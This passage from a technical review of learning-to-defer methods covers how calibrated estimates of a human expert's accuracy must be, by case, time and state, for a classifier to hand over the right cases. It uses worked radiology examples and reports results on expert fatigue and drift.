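*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that sees every true outcome but must pay to see an expert's answer. The system also learns to correct the answers, so a weather model that always forecasts too high is useful once the system subtracts the excess. Until the system has learned the correction, the expert looks worse than it is, and if the system stops asking, it never learns. The proposed algorithm puts an upper bound on how much of an expert's measured error could come from an unfinished correction, and favours experts who might still prove useful. On four test streams, it had a lower total cost than seven methods that used the answers unchanged. The algorithm assumes that asking an expert does not change the outcome, which is true of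 a weather forecast but not of a clinician who takes over a patient's insulin.

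## One-step deferral: how finely the probability must be calibrated

In a one-step system, deferring one case does not affect the next, so the system does not have to plan for later deferrals. Researchers have worked out how finely such a system must calibrate its probabilities to defer the right cases.

### The rule for a single case

A one-step system should defer when the human is more likely than the machine to be right. Let $h(x)$ be the chance that the human is right about a case with description $x$, and let $f(x)$ be the machine's *confidence*, the probability it gives to its best answer. If the confidence is accurate, the rule is to defer when

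$$h(x) > f(x)$$

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that this rule makes the fewest mistakes on average. If calling the human is as bad as making $c$ mistakes, the system should defer when $h(x) - c > f(x)$.

Deferring often makes no difference to the outcome, so it can be the right choice even if it seldom helps, as long as it helps more often than it hurts. The share of cases where it helps minus the share where it hurts is exactly $h(x) - f(x)$, so one-step systems can estimate $h(x)$ and compare it with the machine's confidence.

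### Estimates above 100%

Mozannar and Sontag's method learns this rule with a neural network that has one output for each possible answer and one more for deferring. A *softmax* function turns the outputs into positive shares that sum to 1. Let $p_k$ be the share for answer $k$ and $d$ the share for deferring. Each training case adds $-\log p_k$ for its correct answer $k$ to the training loss, and also $-\log d$ if the expert was right. If $\eta_k$ is the probability that answer $k$ is correct, cases with the same description add on average

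$$-\sum_k \eta_k \log p_k \;-\; h \log d$$

The probabilities $\eta_k$ sum to 1, so the weights in this expression sum to $1+h$. The expression is smallest when the shares are proportional to the weights:

$$p_k = \frac{\eta_k}{1+h} \qquad\qquad d = \frac{h}{1+h} \qquad\qquad h = \frac{d}{1-d}$$

The system defers when $d$ is the largest share. All the shares have the same denominator, so this means comparing $h$ with the largest $\eta_k$, and a fully trained network defers in the right cases. But its estimate of $h$ is unreliable. The share $d$ should be at most 0.5, its value for a perfect expert, but a softmax output can be anywhere between 0 and 1. An output of 0.6 implies that the expert is right with probability 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

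Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, trained the system on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five categories and 20% on the rest. The estimated chance that the expert was right exceeded 1 for 39.4% of the test images. When they capped these values at 1, the ECE was 7.58%. Using $d$ itself as the estimate was much worse, with an ECE of 37% for an expert who was always right on seven categories and guessed on the other three.

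Their alternative is a *one-vs-all* network, which estimates a separate yes-or-no probability for each category and another for whether the expert is right. Each estimate has its own scale from 0 to 1, so none can exceed 1. In the test with the 75% expert, the ECE fell to 3.01%. The drawback is that the probabilities for the ten categories need not sum to 1.

In 2023, Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, showed that softmax itself was not to blame. The same problem affects any training loss of this form that treats deferring as just one more answer, interchangeable with the others. Their *asymmetric softmax* applies the ordinary softmax to the answers alone. From the raw scores $u_k$ for the answers and $u_\perp$ for deferring, it then estimates the expert's chance of being right as

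$$\hat h = \frac{e^{u_\perp}}{e^{u_\perp} + \sum_k e^{u_k} - \max_k e^{u_k}}$$

This lies between 0 and 1, and it exceeds the probability of the best answer exactly when $u_\perp$ is the highest score, so the deferral decisions still depend on which score is highest.

Cao and colleagues compared the three methods, again capping the original softmax estimates at 1. In the CIFAR-100 tests, the simulated expert was right 94% or 75% of the time on 60 of the 100 categories and guessed on the rest. The other two tests used data from real people.

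| ECE of the expert's estimated accuracy | Original softmax | One-vs-all | Asymmetric softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 94% expert | 11.10% | 7.34% | 5.96% |
| CIFAR-100, 75% expert | 18.70% | 6.10% | 5.58% |
| Hate speech | 3.95% | 1.73% | 1.53% |
| ImageNet-16H photographs | 22.92% | 11.57% | 8.13% |

The asymmetric softmax did not always have the lower ECE. When the 94% expert knew only 20 categories, the one-vs-all method's ECE was slightly lower, at 4.35% against 4.63%.

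*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) identifies another weakness of the asymmetric softmax when there are several experts. Its estimate for each expert depends on the scores for the answers, so errors about the experts interfere with training the classifier. In a CIFAR-10 test, the classifier's accuracy fell from 83% with eight largely redundant experts to 68% with 32. The paper's method uses a softmax for the answers and a separate yes-or-no output for each expert, and its classifier stayed at about 91%.

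All the ECE figures above are calculated by grouping cases by predicted probability across the whole test set, so they do not measure whether the estimates are right for particular kinds of case. In Verma and Nalisnick's test, the expert was right on 47.5% of images, so a system that always output 0.475 would have had an ECE of zero without distinguishing the images the expert got right from the rest.

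### When pooling does no harm

A system that pools different kinds of case may still make the right decisions. Suppose a radiologist is right on 95% of adults' scans and 85% of children's scans, and there are equally many of each. A rejector that does not distinguish them estimates 90% for every scan. The effect depends on the machine's confidence, assumed here to be accurate and the same for every scan:

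| Machine's confidence | With the pooled estimate | Best choice | Loss from pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Always defer | Always defer | None |
| 88% | Always defer | Defer only adults' scans | 3 points on children's scans |
| 92% | Never defer | Defer only adults' scans | 3 points on adults' scans |
| 97% | Never defer | Never defer | None |

The pooled estimate has an ECE of zero and a grouping loss of 0.05² = 0.0025 in every row. Pooling leads to wrong decisions only when the machine's confidence is between 85% and 95%, where the machine is better than the human on one kind of scan and worse on the other.

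Improving the machine can therefore make an adequate rejector inadequate. If a new version raises the machine's accuracy from 80% to 92%, the pooled system stops deferring and its overall accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. With separate estimates for adults and children, the system would reach 93.5%. Anyone who replaces the machine should check the rejector again, even if the human and the patients are the same.

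Nalisnick and colleagues prove a general version of this result, their Theorem 4.1. They consider a rejector whose estimate is constant within each group of cases and equals the human's average accuracy there. Let

$$D^* = \{x : h(x) > f(x)\}$$

be the set of cases in which the human is better. The theorem assumes that exact ties between human and machine have probability zero. Its proof also assumes that the machine's outputs are the same throughout each group. The rejector then makes the best possible decisions if and only if every group lies entirely inside $D^*$ or entirely outside it, apart from cases with probability zero. In the paper's notation, the condition is

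$$\sigma(\mathbf{1}_{D^*}) \subseteq \sigma(\tilde\Phi_r)$$

where $\tilde\Phi_r$ is the function that assigns cases to groups. The formula means that one can put $D^*$ together from whole groups without splitting any.

The proof starts from the loss caused by a wrong decision. Choosing the worse of the two raises the chance of a mistake by the difference between $h(x)$ and $f(x)$, so the excess error over all cases is

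$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,|h(x) - f(x)| \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{wrong choice at } x\}\Big]$$

Within a group $A$, the rejector compares the human's average accuracy $h_A$ with a single confidence $f_A$, so it makes the same choice for every case. If the human is better in every case, $h_A$ is above $f_A$ and the system correctly defers. If the human is worse in every case, $h_A$ is below $f_A$ and the system correctly keeps the cases. If the group contains both kinds of case, any single choice is wrong for some of them, so the excess error is positive.

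Two groups are therefore enough for each set of machine outputs, one for cases where the human is better and one for the rest. If the machine's confidence is 80%, the rejector should defer whether the human is right 93% or 99% of the time, so it doesn't have to distinguish between them. It needs finer groups only where the human's advantage changes sign.

### Why the machine's confidence has to be part of the grouping

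The theorem fails if cases with different confidence share a group. Suppose a group contains equal numbers of two kinds of scan:

| | Human's accuracy | Machine's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear scans | 95% | 92% |
| Blurred scans | 70% | 60% |

The human is better at both, so the group lies entirely inside $D^*$. But the human's average accuracy of 82.5% is below 92%, so the system wrongly keeps the clear scans.

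A single group can also be enough even when it contains cases from both inside and outside $D^*$. If the human is right on 90% of every kind of scan and the machine's confidence is 80% on some and 95% on others, the rejector decides correctly every time with all the scans in one group, because it compares 90% with each confidence separately.

Nalisnick and colleagues recommend giving the machine's output to the rejector as an input, which most deferral systems don't do. They say this automatically makes the groups fine enough to separate different outputs. It makes such groups possible but doesn't guarantee them, because a trained rejector can ignore the input and still be calibrated. A developer would have to check that the rejector uses the machine's confidence.

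### What this means for time steps and states

The theorem covers decisions that don't affect later cases, but the same argument applies to a single decision in a sequential system once the designer has fixed the rule for later deferrals. A rejector whose output depends only on the time step makes the right decisions only if, at each time step, deferring is right in every state or in none.

The first four-cell example fails this test. With the threshold of 0.55, the system should defer in state B and not in state A at both time steps, so grouping by time mixes the two kinds of decision. Grouping by state would be enough because the true probability in A, which is 0.2 early and 0.4 late, is below the threshold both times. In the second four-cell example, the right decision depends on the combination of state and time, so only grouping by cell is enough.

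The synthetic test by Joshi and colleagues is more like the first example. The machine acts badly in states 2 to 4 and well elsewhere, so the best choice can differ between patients who are in different states at the same time step. Accurate averages over time would not have been enough to choose correctly in this test.

### A weaker standard

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) introduces *decision calibration*. If predictions are decision-calibrated, people can correctly compute the expected loss of their decision rules from the predictions alone, and they cannot do better by switching to a rule designed for a different loss. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) explains that this requires predictions to be unbiased only over events that matter for choosing an action, whereas full calibration requires them to be unbiased at every predicted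 value.

Decision calibration is a weaker requirement than the one in Theorem 4.1. It ensures that a system makes the best use of its predictions, but it does not test whether those predictions distinguish the right cases, as Theorem 4.1 does. In the example with a machine at 92%, the pooled estimate satisfies decision calibration. The system's estimates that the human is right on 90% of scans and the machine on 92% are correct, and no rule that uses only these two numbers does better than never deferring. The system still loses 3 points on adults' scans compared with a rule that uses the patient's age.

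### Information only the human has

In the example of adults and children, a developer can fix the problem by giving the rejector the patient's age. Sometimes the relevant fact is not in the system's records. Suppose a radiologist remembers an earlier scan of half of the patients, and is right 98% of the time for those patients and 82% for the others. The system has no record of which patients the radiologist remembers, so it can only estimate the radiologist's average accuracy of 90%. If the machine is right 92% of the time, the system never defers. An ideal system would defer whenever the radiologist remembers an earlier scan, and would be right 95% of the time instead of 92%.

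Corollary 4.2 in the paper by Nalisnick and colleagues covers this situation. Let $z$ be the information that only the human has, and $h(x,z)$ the human's accuracy given both kinds of information. A rejector that sees only $x$ can at best use the average

$$\bar h(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \mid x}\big[h(x,z)\big]$$

Its groups then only need to separate the cases where $\bar h(x)$ exceeds $f(x)$ from the rest. This gives the best decisions possible without $z$. These decisions match an ideal system's only if, for every $x$, the human's accuracy stays on the same side of the machine's confidence whatever $z$ is. If the machine's confidence were 80%, the radiologist's hidden knowledge would cause no loss, because 98% and 82% are both higher.

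More data about the same recorded facts cannot remove this loss. A state includes only what the system can observe, so even a system with perfect calibration by cell can defer in the wrong cases. Information hidden from the system is also often the reason for having a human, because a person who saw only $x$ could not be right more often than a machine that already made the best possible use of $x$.

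Nalisnick and colleagues observe that calibrating the rejector to the human's own groups as well, a form of multicalibration, would remove the loss, but the rejector would then need access to the facts that define those groups. They suggest that a rejector that models an expert in such detail might make the expert unnecessary. This is possible if the same facts are also enough to determine the right answer, but often they aren't. A rejector can predict that a Portuguese-speaking moderator will be reliable on Portuguese posts without being able to judge those posts. In the radiology example, a note that an earlier scan exists would be enough to choose who reads the new one, but only someone who has seen the earlier scan can compare the two.

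Another option is to let the human decide who acts. The radiologist knows which patients are familiar and could claim their scans. However, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, show that the human faces the same difficulty. In their model, the human and the machine each see only some features of a situation. The human has to make the same choice in all situations that look alike to her, even if the machine does well in some and badly in others. For example, a driver may hand control to a car without knowing about a hidden driveway ahead, while the car may not know about a sports event nearby. Whether the human or the machine decides, there can therefore be too many handovers in some situations and too few in others. If the human decides, she also has to look at every case, if only briefly, so automation saves less time.

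### Combining two answers

A system can also use both the model's answer and the human's. Nalisnick and colleagues consider this more natural than deferral when the human has a lot of hidden information, because the human's answer carries some of that information into the result. The human must then answer every case.

They simulated it with two features, $x$ for the machine and $z$ for the human, each taking the values 0 to 3. The probability that the correct answer is "yes" rises with both:

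$$P(\text{yes} \mid x,z) = \operatorname{logistic}\Big(-2 + \tfrac{3}{5}x + \tfrac{3}{5}z + \tfrac{1}{6}xz\Big)$$

The function $\operatorname{logistic}(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ turns any number into a probability. The simulated human has an accurate probability of "yes" for each value of $z$, but gives only a single random answer, so a human who is 70% sure of "yes" answers "yes" 70% of the time. The combined predictor makes the best possible use of this answer and the machine's probability.

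The combined predictions had an ECE of zero when cases were grouped by the machine's feature and 0.144 when they were grouped by the human's feature. The latter was 0.090 in a version where the two features were equal more often than chance. The simulation measures the calibration of the combined prediction of the correct answer, not of a deferral probability.

The errors arise because one answer reveals little about how sure the human was. For $x = 0$ and a human answer of "yes", the formula gives a combined probability of about 0.31. The true probability is 0.12 if $z = 0$ and 0.45 if $z = 3$. The human knows which value applies but can't convey it with a single "yes". Asking the human for a probability might help, but people's stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, which is one reason the researchers assumed the human gives only an answer.

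Calibrating the machine better does not always improve the combined predictions of human and machine either. Nalisnick and colleagues tested a method that combines the two using a table of how often people mistake each category for another. The method assumes that the human's and the machine's mistakes are independent within each category. On photographs that 145 people had classified, the best-calibrated version of the machine never gave the best combined predictions. The people and the machine saw the same images, so the method counted some evidence twice. In a test on skin lesions, where the machine saw the image and a simulated human saw only the patient's age, sex and the location of the lesion, the best-calibrated machine gave the best combined predictions.

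### Testing the assumptions

The error formula in Theorem 4.1 uses the machine's confidence as its true chance of being right in each case, but the machine is only assumed to be calibrated over its own groups of cases, which may be coarse. Suppose half the scans are clear and half are blurred. The machine has 80% confidence on every scan but is right on 95% of the clear ones and 65% of the blurred ones, while the human is right on 75% of both. The machine is calibrated overall, and the rule never defers because 75% is below 80%. Deferring the blurred scans would raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, but never deferring is optimal under the theorem because its formula uses 80% for both kinds of scan. Coarse calibration of the machine can therefore cause wrong decisions even if the rejector's estimate of the human is perfect.

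The paper assumes that the human is calibrated too, but the theorem doesn't require this. The proof uses only $h(x)$, the human's chance of being right, so the theorem also holds for an overconfident doctor.

The rejector's estimates need not be exact. Suppose the groups satisfy the theorem's condition, but the estimate of the human's accuracy in each is off by up to 2 points. The system makes a wrong choice only if the machine's confidence lies between the estimate and the human's true average accuracy. The human and the machine then differ by at most 2 points in that group, so the error can reduce accuracy by at most 2 points. However, Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that calibration can be difficult to verify even for moderately fine groups.

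They also take the human and the machine as fixed, although developers can often get better results by training the machine for its role in the team. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, the larger of which the expert classifies perfectly. The machine can separate categories only with a straight line. If it is trained alone, it has to fit both groups and probably fits neither. If it is trained together with the rejector, it can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert, which improves the team's results even though the machine does worse on its own.

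Training the machine this way changes $D^*$ and therefore the groups the rejector has to distinguish. Greenwood and colleagues describe a similar feedback when the human decides whether to use the machine. If people never use a flight-booking agent for business trips, its designer can retrain it on personal trips alone, after which people may start using it in different situations. Repeating these two steps leads to a locally optimal machine, which may not be the best overall. Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best one is computationally hard in general. A designer can use Theorem 4.1 to test a rejector for a given machine, but not to choose the machine.

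Some mistakes may also do more harm than others. Suppose a missed disease is five times as bad as a false alarm. In 100 cases, the machine makes eight mistakes, all of them missed diseases, for a total loss of 40. The human makes ten mistakes, two missed diseases and eight false alarms, for a loss of 18. The system should defer even though the human is right less often. It then has to estimate the probability of each kind of mistake separately, and to group cases so that those where the human's expected loss is lower are separated from the rest.

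Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, measured how much such differences matter in a related setting, where a human's answer updates the machine's probability before the system acts. They define *boundary regret* as the loss from keeping the machine's original action after hearing the answer, which is zero whenever the answer does not change the best action. Suppose the machine gives a 30% probability of disease, and a radiologist's answer would change it to either 10% or 60%. If the system treats patients above 50%, the answer that raises the probability to 60% changes the decision. If false alarms are five times as bad as missed diseases, the threshold is 5/6, and neither answer changes the decision.

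In the study, five radiologists had read 500 chest X-rays for five conditions, which gave 25 combinations of reader and condition. On average, the readers' answers improved the machine's probabilities considerably. When misses and false alarms counted equally, the answers had some estimated value for the decision in all 25 combinations. When false alarms counted five times as much as misses, they had estimated value in only seven. Even among the tenth of cases where machine and reader disagreed most, the reader's answer had no estimated value in an average of 97.4% of cases. The radiologists and their answers were the same in both analyses, so an audit of their knowledge alone would not have shown where to use it.

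These estimates also depend on calibrated probabilities. Shah and colleagues ran simulations where the human's answer should never have changed the action. Shifting the log-odds of the updated probabilities up or down by 1 made the answer appear valuable in 23% to 40% of cases. So an error that would be harmless far from a threshold can send many cases to a human for no benefit.

Finally, the theorem requires the human's accuracy to depend only on the description of the case. If a radiologist is right on 95% of a certain kind of scan in the morning and 85% in the evening, the description has to include the time of day. Otherwise, a machine that is right on 92% of these scans will keep the morning ones, even though it should hand them over.

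## The reverse case: experts whose accuracy changes during the day

A deferral system's estimates of an expert's accuracy can also be correct for every kind of case but wrong at particular times of day. Suppose a radiologist is right on 95% of the first 30 scans of the day and 80% of the last 20, whether they show chests or hands. The radiologist then gets 28.5 + 16 = 44.5 out of 50 right on average, or 89%. If the mix of chest and hand scans is the same all day, a system that ignores the time of day correctly estimates 89% for each kind. But its estimate is 6 points too low for the first 30 scans and 9 points too high for the last 20.

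Suppose the machine is right on 90% of scans all day. A one-step system should defer when the human is more likely to be right. A system that ignores the time uses only the radiologist's average accuracy, which is below 90%, so it never defers and scores 90%. A system that tracks the time gives the first 30 scans to the radiologist, who gets an average of 28.5 right, and leaves the last 20 to the machine, which gets an average of 18 right. The total is 46.5 out of 50, or 93%.

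Tracking the time helps only if the expert is better than the machine at some times and worse at others. Mou and colleagues call this a temporal crossing. The same condition applied to age in the earlier example of adults' and children's scans.

### How much experts change

Mou and colleagues cite a workshop where 197 radiologists read mammograms. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom the radiologists correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. It rose to 81.4% in the mid-afternoon, then fell to 74.0% in the late afternoon. The time of day had no clear effect on how well the radiologists found cancers.

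The researchers also looked for drift in CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each classified 200 small photographs in a row. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points from the first half to the second for only 18 workers, and half of those had failed the attention checks.

### Two ways to follow the expert

Mou and colleagues built two systems that track the expert. The *per-step* version has a separate deferral output for each time step, much as SLTD estimates separate dynamics for each step. It learns when the expert tends to be reliable, but it can't adjust when the expert has an unusual day.

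The *recurrent* version uses a neural network that carries forward a summary of earlier steps. At each step it receives the new case and whether the expert's last known answer was right. In training it receives the result of every expert answer, but in use it receives results only for the cases it defers and otherwise reuses the last result.

The researchers compared both with a standard system that pools all time steps. In the main test, the systems classified CIFAR-10 photographs in sequences of 50. The simulated experts followed the accuracy of three of the 18 workers. Worker 454 was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then became much worse. Worker 1004's accuracy fell to about 15% halfway through and then recovered. Worker 54 improved at first and declined in the second half.

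| System accuracy | Worker 454 | Worker 1004 | Worker 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores time | 90.38% | 91.51% | 93.93% |
| Per-step | 93.83% | 93.52% | 94.86% |
| Recurrent | 93.70% | 93.66% | 94.84% |
| Recurrent, no feedback | 93.34% | 93.62% | 94.80% |

Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points. The simulated expert's accuracy followed the same curve in training and testing, so the time step alone was enough to predict most of the change.

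The researchers then replayed the workers' real answers in place of the simulated ones. The gains over the system that ignores time, in percentage points with 95% intervals, were similar:

| | Worker 454 | Worker 1004 | Worker 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step | 4.5 (2.6 to 6.4) | 1.7 (0.0 to 3.4) | 0.3 (−1.1 to 1.7) |
| Recurrent | 3.8 (1.7 to 6.0) | 1.8 (0.5 to 3.3) | 0.8 (−0.3 to 1.9) |

The replay is a good test of one simplification. The simulated expert finds every photograph equally hard at a given step, while real workers find some harder than others. But the researchers drew the accuracy curves from the same answers they replayed, so the systems had in effect learned in advance when each worker's accuracy would drop. Worker 1004's lapse would probably come at a different point in another session.

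Two further tests changed the expert after training. In one, the simulated expert's accuracy dropped by 15 points for five steps. During the drop, the recurrent system's advantage over the system that ignores time shrank from 2.15 to 0.74 points for worker 1004 and from 0.90 to 0.15 points for worker 54. Feedback was more useful here, adding 0.20 to 0.58 points.

In the other test, the researchers extended the sequences to 60 steps. When worker 54's accuracy in the extra steps was 10 points below its final level in training, the recurrent system did 1.58 points worse than the system that ignores time. The per-step system, which reused its last deferral output, stayed slightly ahead.

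A system gets the expert's answers only on the cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to a tired expert, it can't detect when the expert recovers. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* uses a method that does this, and its tests included experts that drift between perfect accuracy and random guessing.

### A radiologist's week, amplified

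The second test used chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset and a simulated radiologist who tires over a working week. The fatigue pattern came from a study of 117,402 reports by radiology residents, which measured how closely each preliminary report matched the final version reviewed by a senior radiologist. The match generally worsened during the day but recovered somewhat around lunch.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a finding gets a higher score than one without it. With a separate model for each weekday, the average AUROC over 14 findings was 0.792 for the system that ignores time within the day, 0.837 for the per-step version and 0.836 for the recurrent one. With a pattern taken from emergency-department residents, the averages were 0.774, 0.807 and 0.806, respectively.

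These gains depend on an exaggerated drift. Mou and colleagues first scaled the pattern to the range of accuracy that individual radiologists had shown on CheXpert, about 70% to 89%, but the drift was then too small to change the deferral decision over the week. So they doubled the differences between days and multiplied those within a day by six, or by three for the emergency department. The simulated radiologist's accuracy then ranged from 50% to 100%. This stress test, as they describe it, shows that the methods can follow a large drift, but it gives little reason to expect the same benefit with a real radiologist.

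The third test was on detecting hate speech in tweets, with three invented curves for expert accuracy over ten steps. One expert declined steadily from 100% to 55%, another warmed up and then tired, and the third improved with practice. The researchers chose curves that cross the classifier's accuracy of about 88%. The recurrent version gained 0.9 to 1.4 points over the system that ignores time, and the per-step version gained 0.4 to 1.2.

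### Better decisions without a calibration test

In all the simulations, the expert's chance of being right depended only on the time step. A well-trained system that ignores time would therefore estimate the expert's accuracy correctly for every kind of case but incorrectly at most time steps, like the system in the radiologist example.

The paper doesn't report how wrong the estimates were, because Mou and colleagues measured accuracy and the share of cases deferred, not calibration by time. Their systems deferred more when the expert was accurate and less when the expert was tired, so the estimates moved in the right direction. But a system that estimated the radiologist's accuracy at 92% for the first 30 scans and 60% for the last 20 would make the same decisions as one with the correct estimates of 95% and 80%.

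The deferral outputs are also hard to interpret as probabilities because both versions use the original softmax training loss, which can produce estimates above 100%.

### Workload instead of the clock

A system that takes over some of the expert's cases also changes how fast the expert tires. Suppose the radiologist's accuracy falls from 95% to 80% once they have read 30 scans, regardless of the time of day. On past days the radiologist read every scan, so the drop always came after the thirtieth scan of the day. Suppose also that the machine is right on 97.5% of the first 20 scans of a day, which are easy, and on 85% of the remaining 30.

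A system that uses the time of day keeps the first 20 scans, defers the next ten and keeps the last 20, because it predicts that the radiologist will be tired by then. It gets 19.5 + 9.5 + 17 = 46 right, or 92%. But the radiologist has read only ten scans at that point, so is not yet tired. A system that counts the scans the radiologist has read defers all 30 hard ones and gets 19.5 + 28.5 = 48 right, or 96%.

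Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a system that keeps this count. The workload $\rho$ rises by one when the system defers and stays the same when the machine answers. The expert's accuracy first rises with practice and then declines:

$$w(\rho) = \begin{cases} w_0 + (w_{\text{peak}} - w_0)\,(\rho/\rho_1)^2 & \text{if } \rho \le \rho_1 \\[4pt] w_{\text{base}} + \dfrac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{k(\rho - \rho_2)}} & \text{if } \rho > \rho_1 \end{cases}$$

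Here $w_0$, $w_{\text{peak}}$ and $w_{\text{base}}$ are the initial, highest and lowest accuracy, $\rho_1$ is the workload at the peak, $\rho_2$ is the workload halfway through the decline, and $k$ sets how steep the decline is. For a session of 200 cases, one of the paper's example curves starts at 90%, reaches 100% after ten cases and falls to 85% after 75.

Each deferral makes the expert a little less reliable later, so the system has to plan ahead. Zhang and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, with limits on how many cases it may defer. They measured accuracy averaged over every possible split of the work between machine and human. On four image datasets, their method scored 0.9 to 3.0 points higher than the best of four methods that assume the expert's accuracy is constant. On one of these datasets, they also varied how quickly the expert tired. When training and testing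 used the same fatigue pattern, the advantage was 0.8 points for an expert who stayed accurate and 5.0 points for one who tired quickly.

Memory of earlier cases was not enough by itself. Adding the same kind of memory to an ordinary deferral system improved its performance when the human received few cases but worsened it when the human received many.

The humans in these tests were simulated too. The simulation assumes that every case is equally tiring and that nobody recovers within a session. Another test used a decline taken from real mammogram readers, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. The paper's method again did best, although the task was classifying images of colon tissue rather than mammograms.

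### Inferring a change that nobody records

The time-series method of Montreuil and colleagues infers hidden conditions from recent results, rather than using a fixed daily pattern or a count of cases. One hidden state describes what all the experts have in common, and each expert also has a hidden state of its own. A hidden *regime*, such as ordinary or unusual demand, determines how these states change.

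The system is trained on an archive of every expert's past forecasts. In use, it receives the true value after each round, but it receives an expert's forecast only if it consults that expert. If two experts' forecasts are positively correlated, consulting one also improves the system's estimate of the other's forecast. Within a regime, if the correlation is 0.8, observing one forecast reduces the variance of the other by 0.8² = 64%.

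The researchers compared their method with eight others on series from Delhi, Jena and Melbourne, scoring each by its squared forecast error plus any consultation fee. Their method had the lowest total on all three, beating the next best by 9.6% for Jena but only about 1% to 2% for the other two. Allowing for regime changes reduced the total by 43% on synthetic data that had them, but made the results slightly worse (0.116 compared with 0.114) on synthetic data that didn't.

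The experts here are statistical forecasting models, so the results don't show that the method could follow a person's fatigue. The method also receives the correct answer after every round, whether or not it consulted an expert, and many clinics lack that feedback.

### Is time the cause?

The hour of the day is often a proxy for other factors that affect accuracy. *Fatigue in radiology* describes research on nearly three million examinations in which major disagreements over the reading were more common in longer shifts, at higher workloads and late in a shift. The hour of the day combines these factors, so it works as a proxy while the schedule stays the same, but moving a break or the start of a shift could make the learned pattern wrong.

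An apparent effect of time of day can also come from differences in the cases. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* recounts that critics of a well-known study of parole decisions suggested the judges might have ordered the cases by difficulty. Its own data are loan decisions at a bank where software set the order, so the loan officers couldn't have arranged their cases that way.

A similar pattern appeared in Norwegian breast screening, where Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million readings in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*. Radiologists correctly flagged cancer in 7.2 per thousand of the first three readings after a break, but in only 3.8 per thousand of those after the sixty-sixth. The researchers think colleagues had sometimes pointed out suspicious mammograms, which the radiologists then read first. The change was much smaller without the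 first three readings. Sensitivity, the share of cancers the radiologist flagged, fell from 88.6% at the tenth reading to 85.9% at the 150th, while specificity rose from 94.8% to 95.9%.

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) separates changes in the readers from differences in the cases more directly. It uses data from a trial of more than a million women in England, in which pairs of experts read the same cases in opposite orders in many sessions. Both experts called back fewer women as a session went on, so the order of the cases can't explain the change. The share called back fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th woman, with no measurable change in the cancers found. The readers became more accurate during a session, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. A break of at least 20 minutes partly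 reset the pattern, so the number of cases since the last break may be more useful to a deferral system than the time of day.

If a system recorded whether the radiologist was rested or tired, that information would become part of its state, and the error over time would become an error over states. In the opening example, the estimate of 89% would be 6 points too low in the rested state and 9 points too high in the tired one.

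Tracking the time also becomes less effective if the radiologist tires at a different point each day. Suppose fatigue sets in after 20 scans on half of days and after 40 on the other half. The radiologist's average accuracy for scans 21 to 40 is 87.5%. A system that predicts 87.5% is calibrated at each of those time steps, but its estimate is 7.5 points too low for a rested radiologist and 7.5 too high for a tired one. It handles all of those scans itself and scores 92% over the day, while a system that recorded fatigue would still score 93%.

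Mou and colleagues note that measurements of the expert's condition, such as biomarkers, could replace the time step in their method. They also warn that employers could use records of an expert's accuracy to monitor individual workers, and recommend using these records only to decide when to defer.

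## How to measure calibration by time, by state and by cell

The experiments on sequential deferral and on tiring experts measured rewards and accuracy, not how far the learned probabilities were from the true ones by time and by state. That distance is fairly easy to measure in a simulator, because an analyst can replay the same moment with and without deferral. Records of past patients show only one of the two outcomes for each patient, so the analyst has to estimate the other.

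### Paired runs in a simulator

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the cost of a call, the deferral threshold and the rule for all later deferrals.
2. Run the whole system for many episodes. The fraction of decisions in each cell is its visit share. At each visit, save the simulator's full internal condition.
3. Restart from a saved condition twice. The expert chooses the next action in one run and the machine in the other. After that step, both runs follow the same deferral rule.
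4. Take the total reward of the expert's run and subtract the cost of the call and the total reward of the machine's run. The result is the gain from deferring.
5. Repeat this for perhaps 1,000 pairs in each cell, and compare the results with the learned probability.

The saved conditions matter because a state is only a summary. Two patients in the same glucose range may differ in what they have just eaten, so the pairs should include such patients as often as they occur. Both sides of the comparison must also use the same deferral cost. Joshi and colleagues set the cost to zero for their 2022 histograms of learned probabilities but tuned it when they measured rewards, so the histograms may not show the probabilities that the best system used.

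The pairs can test either meaning of a true deferral probability. The sign of the average gain shows whether deferring is better in expectation, and the share of pairs with a positive gain is the true deferral probability in the usual sense.

That share depends on how the analyst pairs the runs. In the earlier cell, the machine harms 30% of patients and the expert 10%, with no penalty for calling the expert. If chance events in the two runs are independent, deferring is better in 27% of pairs and worse in 7%. If the same random number decides the outcome in both runs, deferring is better in 20% and never worse. The average gain is 20 percentage points either way, so an analyst who reports the share should state how they paired the runs. Sharing random numbers makes the estimate of the average gain less noisy. Here it lowers the variance of the difference within a pair from 0.30 to 0.16, so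 about half as many pairs give the same precision.

In the insulin simulator, a run from a randomly chosen cell lasts 48.5 steps on average, so a thousand pairs for every cell take about 121 million simulated steps.

### What to report

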